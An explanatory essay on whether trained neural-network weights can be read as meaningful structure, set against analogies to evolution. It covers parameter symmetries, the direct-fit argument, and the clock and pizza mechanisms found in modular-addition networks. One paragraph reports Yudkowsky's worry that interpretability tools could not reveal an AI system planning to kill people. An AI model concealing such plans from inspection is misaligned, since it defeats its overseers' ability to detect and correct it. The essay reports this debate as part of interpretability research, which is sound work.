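# Whether a Trained Neural Network's Weights Can Be Read as Meaningful Structure, and How Far Training Resembles Evolution

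## Trained networks, weights and what it would mean to read them

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights or parameters. It takes in a picture, a sentence or a board position as a list of numbers and produces another list, which people read as a label, a next word or a move. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by changing them in small steps until the outputs fit a large body of examples. The chatbots and image generators of the 2020s are networks of this kind, often with billions of weights.

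Researchers disagree about what a trained network's weights contain. Some think the weights record a flexible fit to a great deal of data, and that it is a mistake to look for a design in them. Others think training leaves the weights with working procedures that nobody wrote, and that patient study can recover these procedures, which is the aim of mechanistic interpretability. The dispute involves biology because evolution also produced intricate working parts without a designer, and because experience shapes some of a brain's wiring.

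### What a network computes

The unit of a network is the neuron, a small calculation loosely inspired by a brain cell. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant of its own, and passes the sum through a fixed, simple function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. In symbols:

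a = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the inputs and the w's are the weights. The constant b is the bias, an adjustable parameter like the weights. The result a is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next.

Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations depend on the input. For example, a network with one hidden neuron might compute 3·ReLU(2x), where 2 is the weight going into the neuron and 3 is the weight coming out. With these weights, an input of x = 1 gives an activation of 2 and an output of 6, while x = 5 gives an activation of 10 and an output of 30. For any negative x, both are zero.

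Larger networks have far more connections than neurons. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, counts one constant per neuron and N² connection strengths for N neurons that all connect to each other, so a thousand neurons need about a million weights. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes one way of thinking about what these numbers do, in which the parameters implement an algorithm that transforms activations, step by step, into an output. This is a learned algorithm, since training produced it.

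### How gradient descent changes the weights

Training needs a score. The loss is a number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the training data, for instance the squared difference between the output and the correct answer. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeating one update:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is the list of all the weights, L is the loss, and η, the learning rate, is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The gradient ∇L contains one slope for each weight, which is how fast the loss would change if that weight alone increased slightly. The minus sign means that each weight moves in the direction that would lower the loss.

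If the training data pair the input 1 with the answer 9, the earlier network 3·ReLU(2x) outputs 6, so the loss is (6 − 9)² = 9. For an inner weight w, the loss at x = 1 is (3w − 9)². Its slope is 2·(3w − 9)·3, which is −18 at w = 2. With η = 0.01, the new weight is 2 − 0.01·(−18) = 2.18. The output rises to 6.54 and the loss falls to about 6.05.

A real training run updates all the weights at once and repeats the update many times. An algorithm called backpropagation computes all the slopes in one backward pass through the layers. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual variant, estimates the slopes from a small random sample of the data at each step, because using all the data every time would take too much computation.

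The update contains no reference to curves, grammar or any particular way of solving the task. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. Anyone with the file of weights has a complete description of the network, including every multiplication. Yet Lillicrap and Kording wrote that they could not say how it tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the weights.

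### Why one weight means little alone

The 2 in 3·ReLU(2x) does not measure how much x matters to the network, because the same function can be written with a different inner weight. For any positive k, ReLU(kz) = k·ReLU(z), so 3·ReLU(2x) and 1·ReLU(6x) both equal 6·ReLU(x). The inner weight is three times as large in the second version, but both give 6 at x = 1, 30 at x = 5, and zero for negative x.

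The same rescaling works on any ReLU neuron in a larger network. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) states the general rule that multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive α and dividing its outgoing weights by α does not change the function. The product of incoming and outgoing weight stays the same (2 × 3 = 6 × 1), and so do the signs, because α is positive. A sound reading of the weights has to rely on quantities like these.

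The order of neurons within a layer is just as arbitrary. The network 3·ReLU(2x) + 5·ReLU(−x) has two hidden neurons, and swapping them along with their weights only swaps two terms in a sum. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts n! orderings and n independent scaling factors for a layer of n neurons. Ten neurons therefore have 3,628,800 orderings, each with ten scaling factors that can be changed without affecting the output. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) adds two further changes that preserve the function. One inserts a neuron whose outgoing weights are zero, so its incoming weights can take any value. The other duplicates a neuron and halves the outgoing weights of both copies. A weight can therefore be large without affecting the output, or small only because a duplicate neuron makes the same contribution.

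The weights as a whole are still not arbitrary. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys what mathematicians have proved about whether a network's function determines its weights. For networks that use the smooth function tanh instead of ReLU, the function determines the weights under known conditions, except for the order of the neurons and flips of sign. ReLU networks can also compute the same function with weights that no rescaling relates. For example, a neuron with an incoming weight of 0 outputs zero on every input whether its bias is 0 or −1. Still, the freedom in the weights is mostly like a physicist's freedom to choose units. The number 2 has no meaning without a unit, but the calculation is just as definite whichever unit is chosen.

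Two networks that compute the same function can compute different functions after further training, because each step depends on the scale of the weights, which can't be seen in the outputs. Suppose both versions above take one step on the same example, with both weights updated and η = 0.01. The first becomes 3.12·ReLU(2.18x) and outputs 6.80 at x = 1. The second becomes 1.36·ReLU(6.06x) and outputs 8.24.

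### Four senses of "meaningful structure"

People who argue over whether weights have meaningful structure often have different claims in mind. At least four are in circulation.

One sense of "meaningful structure" is structure that somebody intended. People choose how many layers a network has, which neurons connect, what the loss is and what data go in. Convolutional networks, a standard design for images, apply the same small grid of weights at every position in the picture, because engineers wanted an object to count as the same object wherever it appears. The engineers intended this repetition, but normally not the values in the grid. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that the company designs the rules of training, not the particular behaviours that come out. Finding out whether anyone intended a pattern means asking the engineers or reading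 their code, and hardly involves the trained weights.

A different claim is that a part does an identifiable job. The test is to remove or alter the part and see what happens to the outputs. A part can have a job without a designer, as the heart does in pumping blood. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) takes up the account of the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who names three processes that can stabilise a behaviour and so settle what counts as success at it: natural selection, contribution to an individual's persistence, and learning from feedback. Training a network looks like a case of learning from feedback. If it is, parts of a network can have functions even though no one designed them.

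Legibility is the further claim that someone can see a part's job in the raw neurons or weights, without first converting them into other quantities. According to *Visualizing Weights*, the difficulty is that researchers can observe every activation and every weight but don't know what the values represent. A part can do its job perfectly and still be illegible, as Zhao and colleagues' simplest example shows. In a two-layer network without any ReLU, the output is W₂W₁x, where x is the input and W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights. For any invertible table g, replacing W₁ with gW₁ and W₂ with W₂g⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, because g⁻¹ and g cancel. But a quantity that was in one hidden neuron before the change may now be spread across all of them. A ReLU between the layers rules out most such mixtures, which is some reason to treat single neurons in ReLU networks as natural units, though several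 properties may still share a neuron.

The most ambitious claim is that parts of the network mirror structure in the world. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) define this precisely. Let M be a simplified description of the world, such as the position of the pieces on a board. A network contains M if some simple function, such as a linear one, recovers M from the activations. The function must be simple because a complicated one could compute M itself. Li and colleagues also require that no equally simple function recover M from the raw input, since otherwise M was already in the data rather than something the network learned. Accurate prediction alone is not enough. A program could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe from a stored table of move sequences, but they see little use in saying that it has a model of the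 game.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. An engineer may add a layer for a purpose, but training may leave it idle. Activations may mirror the position on a board even though the rest of the network doesn't use them. The tic-tac-toe table does a job without mirroring anything. If deleting a neuron makes a network's grammar fail, the neuron matters to grammar, but it might carry a grammatical category or merely keep the activations in a range that later layers can handle.

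### Features, circuits and faithfulness

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "curve" or "French text". *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay that set much of the field's vocabulary, defines a feature more broadly as any single number computed from the input. In practice, this is the activation of a neuron or a weighted combination of several neurons, which the essay calls a direction. A feature is meaningful if it responds to a property that people can put into words. The term is still used loosely, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds it applied to neurons, directions and the nodes of circuits.

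Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adapt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for deciding whether a pattern of activations represents something. For example, a network that sorts photographs of animals might have a pattern that represents fur. First, the pattern must carry information about fur. Second, the network must use that information, so that erasing it makes the sorting worse. Third, the pattern must be able to misrepresent. If researchers copy it from the processing of a cat photograph into the processing of a lizard photograph, the network should become more likely to treat the lizard as furry. A correlation between a neuron's activation and fur shows only that the first condition is met.

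A circuit is a set of connected parts that together perform one identifiable job. Olah and colleagues define its nodes as features and its connections as the weights between them. OpenAI also requires the circuit to be sufficient, so that it still does the job when researchers remove the rest of the network, and necessary, so that the network fails at the job when they delete the circuit.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the network computes, beyond matching its outputs. Suppose one program adds the whole numbers from 1 to n in a loop, and another calculates n(n + 1)/2. They always give the same answer, but the formula is a false account of how the looping program works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call agreement in outputs behavioural faithfulness. For explanatory faithfulness, an explanation's intermediate steps must also match the network's activations at each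 layer. Taken literally, that standard is a little too strict, because the match has to allow for changes in the scale and order of the activations. For example, 3·ReLU(2x) and 1·ReLU(6x) always give the same output, so one explanation should serve for both, even though their intermediate activations at x = 1 are 2 and 6.

### Three biological processes

Comparisons between training and biology draw on evolution, development and learning, which *Born to Learn* (2017) treats as three separate processes that shape the brain.

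| Process | Timescale | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Generations; for animal brains, hundreds of millions of years | How common each heritable variant is in a population |
| Brain development | In humans, from the first weeks after conception into early adulthood | The cells and connections of one growing brain |
| Learning within a life | Seconds to decades | Mainly the strength of connections in one brain, and with it behaviour |

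Natural selection is change in a population that occurs because heritable variants differ in how well they reproduce. It affects a brain's wiring only through the genome, the animal's full set of genetic instructions. Development links the genome to the wiring. *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution* (2022) uses "development" in a narrow sense taken from molecular biology, which includes every process that creates an organism from its genetic specification. In a brain, that means growth and wiring shaped by genes, spontaneous activity and experience.

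Zador calculates that the human genome is far too small to list the brain's connections, so development cannot simply copy out a wiring diagram. A human brain has about 10¹¹ biological neurons with more than a thousand connections each, and listing the target of every connection would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters at two bits each, which makes it several hundred thousand times too small. A worm with 302 biological neurons can have nearly the same wiring in every individual, but a mammal's genome has to supply rules for wiring and leave the details to development.

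The border between development and learning is blurred. *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (2020) notes that innate abilities can develop after birth, following a predictable course in early life. Zador's example is the map of space in a rat's brain, which appears the first time a pup explores outside the nest. The capacity to form a map is therefore innate, but the particular map depends on where the pup has been.

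Neuroscientists and psychologists use "learning" to mean a lasting change in behaviour that results from experience within one life. In machine learning, the word covers any process that extracts regularities from data and stores them in the weights, which Zador points out includes much of what animals get from evolution. So an engineer who says that a network learned to see doesn't necessarily mean that it learned as an infant does.

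## The argument that weights only fit the data

Some neuroscientists think that networks and infants learn in more similar ways than the different words used to describe them suggest. Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) argue in *Direct-fit to nature* that brains and artificial networks both learn by adjusting huge numbers of connections until their behaviour fits the world, a process they call direct fit. Like natural selection, direct fit can produce something that works without any model of why it works. On this view, a researcher who finds an elegant rule in a trained network has learned something about the training data, and perhaps very little about the network.

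### Fitting without finding the rule

A model is over-parameterised when it has far more adjustable numbers than the pattern in its data seems to need. Statistics textbooks warn against such models. If ten noisy points come from a parabola, a formula with three constants can roughly recover the parabola and predict points well outside their range. A curve with hundreds of constants can pass through all ten points but swing wildly between them. Hasson and colleagues think this warning applies to small, narrow datasets. With dense data and some regularisation, which favours smooth or sparse solutions during training, a flexible model can interpolate, predicting each new case from similar examples around it. Extrapolation, which means predicting beyond the range of the examples, requires the underlying rule.

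They demonstrated the difference on a sine wave. They trained a network of 902 neurons and about 180,600 weights on 10,000 noisy points with x between −5 and 5. On new points in that range, it predicted as well as the sine formula itself. When they tested it from −15 to 15, its predictions were poor outside the trained range. They trained a second network, built for sequences, to continue waves of 2.5 to 4.5 cycles per second, leaving out waves of exactly 3 and 4. It could continue waves at 3 and 4, but failed at 1, 2, 5 and 6.

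In another test, the data followed the sine wave between −5 and 5 but took a random path on either side, where the sine formula could not predict it. The first network, retrained on 30,000 points from the whole range, predicted new points throughout. Hasson and colleagues think that real life is more like this case. If no short formula exists, a model that can only interpolate loses little, as long as its examples cover nearly all the inputs it will receive.

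One of Hasson and colleagues' two large examples is FaceNet, a face-recognition network from 2015. It reduces a picture from 145,200 numbers (220 × 220 pixels in three colours) to 128. Training adjusts 140 million weights so that pictures of the same person are close together in this 128-number space and pictures of different people are further apart. The training set had 200 million images of 8 million people. FaceNet also works on new people and scores 95 to 99% on common benchmarks, although no engineer told it which facial features to use. Hasson and colleagues say it can recognise new people because almost any new face falls among faces from the training set. They say the same network would do badly on East Asian faces if the training set had none, much as people are worse at telling apart faces of a kind they seldom see.

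The other example is GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which has about 1.5 billion weights and learned to predict the next word from 8 million documents. It could answer questions, summarise and translate to some degree, though nobody trained it specifically for these tasks. Hasson and colleagues grant that models of this kind may pick up some syntax from the text, but they would treat it as they treat the sine wave in their small network. That network contains something like a sine function between −5 and 5, but only because the experimenters put it in the data. Hasson and colleagues call it an incidental by-product of fitting, which the network does not use to go beyond its examples.

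Hasson and colleagues make the same complaint about research on brains. An experimenter who varies only the spacing of some stripes may find neurons whose activity changes with the spacing, and conclude that the brain encodes it. The result may reflect the experiment more than the brain, because nothing else was varied. Hasson and colleagues argue that reading elegant design into such results repeats the mistake of biologists before Darwin, who saw a purpose behind every organ. They also call an artificial network a glass box rather than a "black box", because engineers know its architecture, learning rule, objective and every weight. In their view, people find it opaque only because they expect to find rules that humans can read.

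### From "no designer" to "no structure"

With its steps spelled out, the argument looks like this:

1. Nobody designs the inner workings of a trained network. Training only makes changes that tend to lower the loss.
2. With dense data, a flexible network can reach a low loss by interpolating, without the rule that produced the data.
3. If something like a rule does turn up inside the network, it came from the data.
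4. So the weights have no meaningful structure of their own, and researchers should study the architecture, the learning rule, the objective and the data instead.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. It is a little blunter than anything Hasson and colleagues write, but it is what people usually mean when they say that a network is "just" fitting data.

The absence of a designer rules out only intended structure. Hasson and colleagues themselves list photosynthesis, gills, wings and retinas as products of a blind process, and all of these have parts with functions. Selection by results produced those parts, so training a network by its results is a poor reason to expect it to have none. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also start from the fact that networks are grown rather than built, and they conclude that researchers should study them as natural scientists study organisms, by observation,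 conjecture and refutation.

The sine experiment shows that a network can fit data without using the underlying rule, but not that networks generally do so. A network's failure outside its trained range also doesn't reveal how it works within that range. A pocket calculator with an eight-digit display adds by an exact procedure, even though it fails on longer numbers. Researchers later found that a small network trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, had learned a trigonometric procedure that nobody had programmed into it.

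The large examples are also hard to explain as interpolation between stored cases. FaceNet has fewer weights than it had training images. GPT-2's weights take up about 6 gigabytes at the usual four bytes each, while its training text took up 40. Neither network has room to store its examples unchanged, so training has to find regularities that stand in for many examples at once. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, for a stronger claim, that a model that predicts text well enough must have extracted the rules of the reality behind the text. The sizes alone don't support that claim, since ordinary file compression also shrinks text without learning much about the world, but fitting the data can still push a network to find rules.

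"Interpolation" is hard to define for such networks. The sine network's trained range is an interval on a line, but nobody can draw the border of the trained range for pictures made of 145,200 numbers, still less for language. Whatever a network gets right could then easily be counted as inside the range. In 2020 Hasson and colleagues thought that developing mathematics seemed out of reach for direct-fit models, although they left open how far such models might go. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra using the Chinese remainder theorem to make small networks count, and backing other answers with exact proofs. This can be called interpolation among the mathematics in Astra's training text, but interpolation in that sense no longer excludes working with rules.

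A rule that came from the data can still be in the network, just as a key's shape comes from a lock but is still in the key. Hasson and colleagues describe an experiment in which a network trained on images with shuffled labels memorised nearly all of them but was useless on new images. When the same network was trained on the same images with the right labels, it could also recognise new ones. Hasson and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. But even if the data were deleted after training, only the weights trained on the right labels would recognise new images.

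Their best reply is that although researchers can find rule-like patterns in a network, finding one doesn't show that the network uses it. Biologists have made a similar mistake by confidently assigning functions to organs without enough evidence. They also expect each feature to be spread over many neurons, and each neuron to take part in many features, so a search for parts with clear, separate functions could fail even if the network as a whole does something orderly. Both points are fair. The first is a reason to test each part by altering it, as physiologists do with hearts. The second is a prediction about particular networks, and knowing how training works isn't enough to settle it.

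They are also right that an explanation of the weights must include the training data. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), a language model read the weights of a network for satellite images and connected a green feature with one of the outputs, but it called that output "frog" when the output stood for trees. In *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), researchers gave Claude, Anthropic's language model, the weights of networks that play Atari games and asked it to name the game. Its correct answers relied partly on noticing which few bytes of the game's memory had unusually large weights. Claude could see this in the weights, but it had to remember from elsewhere what those bytes stood for.

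*What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026), an essay on language and algorithms, presents a more radical version of the sceptical view. It calls the search for rules in such a network nonsensical, because the network was trained on examples that are not expressed as rules. The modular addition network is an awkward case for this argument too, because its examples were only sums with their answers.

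### Compressibility, from tic-tac-toe to Go

Lillicrap and Kording give similar advice for a better reason. They think people understand something only when they can describe it compactly, and they doubt that a capable trained network has a compact description.

They illustrate this with two games. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows how many rules perfect play in Go would need. Players have written books about the game for centuries without coming close to a complete account. The rules also have a heavy tail, meaning that those left out of any short list of the most useful ones still matter a great deal. Even if a game lasts 800 moves with only 100 reasonable options at each, there are 100⁸⁰⁰, or 10¹⁶⁰⁰, possible games. Knowledge that rules out half of them leaves 5 × 10¹⁵⁹⁹, and it would take more than 5,300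 such halvings to get down to one.

The everyday world is even harder to summarize, because so many facts about it don't follow from any general principle. Adults know, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. People know similar facts about perhaps 30,000 kinds of object. Lillicrap and Kording, who give the balloon example, report that as of 2019 engineers could not readily shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 weights, and even the shrunken versions were not readable.

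So they divide a network into principles and data. The principles are the architecture, loss and learning rule. An engineer who knows them can build variants for other tasks. In their view, the weights record what the training data contributed, and nobody should hope to communicate that. They recommend that neuroscientists, too, study how the brain learns to work rather than the workings that result.

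Incompressibility is a much stronger reason for pessimism than the lack of a designer, because it limits how short a full explanation can be. A partial explanation can still be short and useful. A telephone directory can't be shortened much either, but anyone can look up a number in it. If a network had a small amount of general machinery and a large store of particular facts, a researcher could explain the machinery and how to look up the facts, without listing them.

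A short description can also leave a network unexplained. The training code, the data and the random starting weights determine the trained network, apart from small differences in how computers round numbers. For modular addition, one line of code generates all the data, so this description fits on a page. Someone could memorize it and still not know how the network adds. Similarly, William Harvey worked out in 1628 that the heart pumps blood around the body, more than two centuries before Darwin explained how such organs could arise, and he could not have learned it from Darwin's theory.

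Lillicrap and Kording anticipate part of this objection. Temperature and pressure usefully summarize a gas, though nobody can track its atoms, because the atoms are interchangeable. They argue that brain cells are not interchangeable, since each may carry traces of the animal's whole history, and that a summary that omits what was learned about balloons cannot deal with balloons. This is a good argument against a summary meant to replace the network, but a weaker one against a summary that explains how the network handles a particular kind of question. Lillicrap and Kording also concede that people may one day understand a network trained on ImageNet.

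Lillicrap and Kording propose a test: if researchers had a good language for describing trained networks, they could use it to write a powerful network directly, with no training. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani's benchmark comes close to such a test for small networks. GPT-6 Astra had to build, repair or analyse networks by working on the weights, without training or fitting anything. It succeeded in all 85 attempts to construct a network when the specification settled what counted as correct, but in only 19 of 41 when the new network had to do well on real data that GPT-6 Astra had no access to. Over the whole benchmark, 241 of its 243 failures involved weights that came from training. The networks were small, so size was not the obstacle. Lillicrap and Kording would expect this pattern, in which exact rules are easier to write into weights than the peculiarities of the world. However, a newer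 version, GPT-6.2 Astra, did much better on a sample of the hardest tasks.

Trained networks also look untidier than designed ones. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) compares hand-made and trained networks with the same layers by counting groups of linked neurons as they process points from the four quadrants of a plane. One hand-made network had the same 22 groups for every quadrant. Its trained counterpart had between 24 and 220, and the researchers could not explain these groups as they had explained those in the hand-made network. This is evidence that trained networks are less elegant, but their weights could still form a mechanism.

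The advice to study learning now has a research programme behind it. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue for a "learning mechanics", a mathematical theory of how training shapes networks. Like Hasson and colleagues, they say that the process is fully visible but hard to understand because it is complex. They expect the theory to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning, so they do not offer it as a substitute for looking inside networks. They compare it to physics, and mechanistic interpretability to biology. They also review evidence that separately trained networks often develop similar internal representations, though how similar depends on the measure. If the data cause this similarity, as they suspect, then Hasson and colleagues are right about where the structure comes from, but the structure is still in the networks.

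### "Giant inscrutable matrices"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote of "giant inscrutable matrices" in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. The phrase is a slogan in AI safety debates for the complaint that weights are unreadable. A matrix is a table of numbers, here the weights between two layers. Yudkowsky thinks something definite goes on inside a network, not that the weights only fit the data. But he thinks nobody can read it, and that the graphs researchers draw would not reveal whether a system was planning to kill people. He also thinks that whatever goes on inside GPT-3, a language model from 2020, is probably so alien that it would not translate into human ideas even if people could see past the numbers.

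By 2023, defenders of neural networks were replying that the networks are hard to understand because of the complexity of what they model, not because they are made of matrices. They argued that any system that predicted human writing as well as the best language models would have to represent most of what people write about, and they expected it to be just as hard to understand. Decades of work on hand-written rules had produced nothing comparable. Brains are also huge networks of simple units, and they are harder to study because nobody can copy out all their connection strengths or pause them between steps. So there may be no equally capable alternative that is easier to understand.

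In a comment on Wyeth's *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025), a reader asks whether the source code of an intelligent machine includes the fact that tyres are usually black. If it does, it must also include an enormous number of other such facts, which makes it too long to read. If it doesn't, it must define a way of learning that tyres are black. Such code may be short and clear, but so was the code that trained GPT-3.

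Wyeth's essay also draws on a theorem that Shane Legg proved in 2006. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Legg showed that a program able to learn to predict every sequence up to a given complexity must itself be about that complex. Wyeth applies this to the trained model rather than to the short code that trains it, because the trained model is what learns new patterns from a user's text. The theorem doesn't strictly cover language models, which need to predict only the sequences that people are likely to write, but it suggests that a very general predictor is unlikely to be very small.

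The dilemma establishes that a knowledgeable machine will be big, but not that it must be as tangled as present networks. Programmers who want to check a large program restrict how people write it from the start, and a learning method might likewise store what it learns in separate, labelled pieces. The failure of hand-written rules is weak evidence against this, because nobody would be writing the pieces by hand. However, no such method has matched ordinary networks across the range of human text. Such a method also wouldn't resolve Yudkowsky's worry about alien contents, since a label doesn't help if it names an idea that people don't have.

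Interpretability researchers also rely on an assumption, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the "weak principle of explanatory optimism". It holds, roughly, that people can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligent system if its knowledge is not too complex. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) calls this a conjecture that researchers usually leave unstated. The absence of a designer does not refute it, nor does the sheer number of facts about the world, and general arguments about training cannot confirm it. Researchers have to check it on actual networks, one mechanism at a time.

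## Two algorithms found inside networks: modular addition and line breaking

Researchers have checked one mechanism unusually closely in a network that does clock arithmetic. Addition modulo 113 uses the whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracts 113 from any total of 113 or more, so 100 + 20 gives 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on such sums and then worked out from its weights and activations how it got the answers.

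The network was a transformer, the design behind today's language models. A transformer turns each token, or input symbol, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Attention heads copy information between positions in the input, and neurons process the result. This network had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons. It gave each of the 113 possible answers a score, called a logit, and its answer was the one with the highest logit. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

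The tokens are arbitrary labels, so nothing in the input puts 4 closer to 5 than to 90. Replacing the numbers with 113 unrelated pictures would not change the task. A network that interpolates between similar examples needs a measure of which numbers are similar, and here it had to learn one during training.

### Addition on a circle

Training arranged the numbers on circles. For a chosen whole number k, called a frequency, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/p, where p is 113. With k = 1 the numbers go round the circle once in order, like the hours on a clock, while with k = 14 each number is 14 places on from the one before. The embedding of a contains the coordinates of its point, cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p), for several frequencies.

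On a circle, adding numbers means adding angles, and passing a full turn subtracts p automatically. The network holds coordinates rather than angles, so it needs two identities from school trigonometry. With w short for 2πk/p:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

On Nanda and colleagues' account, the attention heads and neurons compute these two quantities. The final weights then compare the result with every candidate answer c:

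cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

For each c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants that training has stored in the weights, so this step only requires multiplying by them and adding the results. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer. The logit of c is roughly the sum of these cosines over the frequencies, each multiplied by its own constant.

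In a smaller example, p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, so the right answer is 1. At k = 1, neighbouring numbers are 51.4° apart. The angles of 3 and 5 are 154.3° and 257.1°, which add up to 411.4°. That is a full turn plus 51.4°, the angle of 1. If every frequency counts equally, the candidates score as follows.

| Candidate answer c | k = 1 only | k = 1 and 2 | k = 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (right) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
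| 0 and 2 | 0.623 | 0.401 | −0.5 |
| 3 and 6 | −0.223 | −1.123 | −0.5 |
| 4 and 5 | −0.901 | −0.277 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to give the right answer the highest score, but 0 and 2 are close behind because they are next to it on the circle. On the second circle, the angle between each of them and the right answer is twice as large, so adding k = 2 increases the right answer's lead from 0.377 to 1.599.

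Combining frequencies matters more at p = 113, where a single frequency gives the right answer a score of 1 and the best wrong answers 0.998. Slight errors in the activations could then make a wrong answer score highest. But the best wrong answers differ from one frequency to another, and only the right answer gets the full score from all of them. The network relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong one about 2.59.

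### Checking the reading

The Fourier transform can rewrite any list of numbers as a sum of waves, so finding waves in a network is no evidence by itself. But this network uses strikingly few. Of 56 distinct frequencies, only six are sizeable in the embeddings, and only five play much of a role later on. The weights from the neurons to the logits consist almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues measured how strongly the neurons' activations matched each pattern, the results were close to cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)), as the identities require. The complete formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the logits.

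They also removed individual frequencies from the logits. Removing any one of the five raised the loss considerably, and removing any other did no harm. When they kept only the ten patterns in the neurons' output, the loss halved. When they deleted those ten and kept everything else, the loss rose to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 that results from giving all 113 answers equal probability. So the patterns are both sufficient and necessary for the network to do modular addition, which is OpenAI's standard for a circuit.

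They replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas, each using the sines and cosines of a single frequency. The loss rose by 3% and accuracy stayed the same. This comes close to explanatory faithfulness, but the match isn't perfect. Several of the simplified versions had a lower loss than the original, so the network must also contain something the formulas omit that slightly interferes with the addition.

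### From memorising to adding

Early in training, before the network added this way, it got nearly all of its training pairs right but did badly on the others. After around 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, it suddenly got the others right too. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues could track the mechanism as it formed because they knew which frequencies to look for. They removed the five frequencies from the logits at each stage and measured the loss on the training pairs. For the first 1,400 epochs the loss fell even without these frequencies, so the network was memorising its examples in some other way. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, performance on the training pairs depended increasingly on the five frequencies, although results on unseen pairs hardly changed. Those results improved sharply later, while the network was losing what remained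 of the memorised answers.

Weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight a little at each step, drove the change. It favours solutions with small weights, and the circular mechanism needs smaller weights than a memorised list does. Without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, these networks did not grok.

This history is hard to explain if weights merely fit the data. The network fitted its training pairs almost perfectly both before and after the change, but by different means, which we can identify only by examining the weights and activations. As Hasson and colleagues would expect, the data do affect how the change happens. With enough training pairs, the delay disappears and the network improves on seen and unseen pairs together.

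### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, asked whether networks always find this procedure, which they named the clock. They trained transformers on addition modulo 59. In some, they fixed the attention to weight every position equally, which prevented the attention heads from multiplying anything. These networks also put the numbers on circles and got every sum right, but they apparently used a different procedure, which the paper calls the pizza.

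The pizza procedure averages the two input points instead of adding their angles. In the example with p = 7, the pairs (4, 4), (0, 1), (3, 5) and (2, 6) all have the answer 1. At k = 1 their midpoints lie on one line through the centre of the circle, though not all on the same side of the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only has to find which line a midpoint is closest to. The procedure is called "pizza" because these lines divide the disc into slices.

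A midpoint's angle is half the angle of a + b, or half a turn away from that, so the network must double it. ReLU neurons can do this approximately. Two of them make an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. The resulting score is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

which is the clock's score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. That distance is 1 for (4, 4), 0.623 for (3, 5) and only 0.223 for (2, 6), whose points are almost opposite each other. A pair like (2, 6) is hard to classify on this circle. At k = 2 its midpoint is 0.901 from the centre, so here several frequencies also cover for one another's weak spots.

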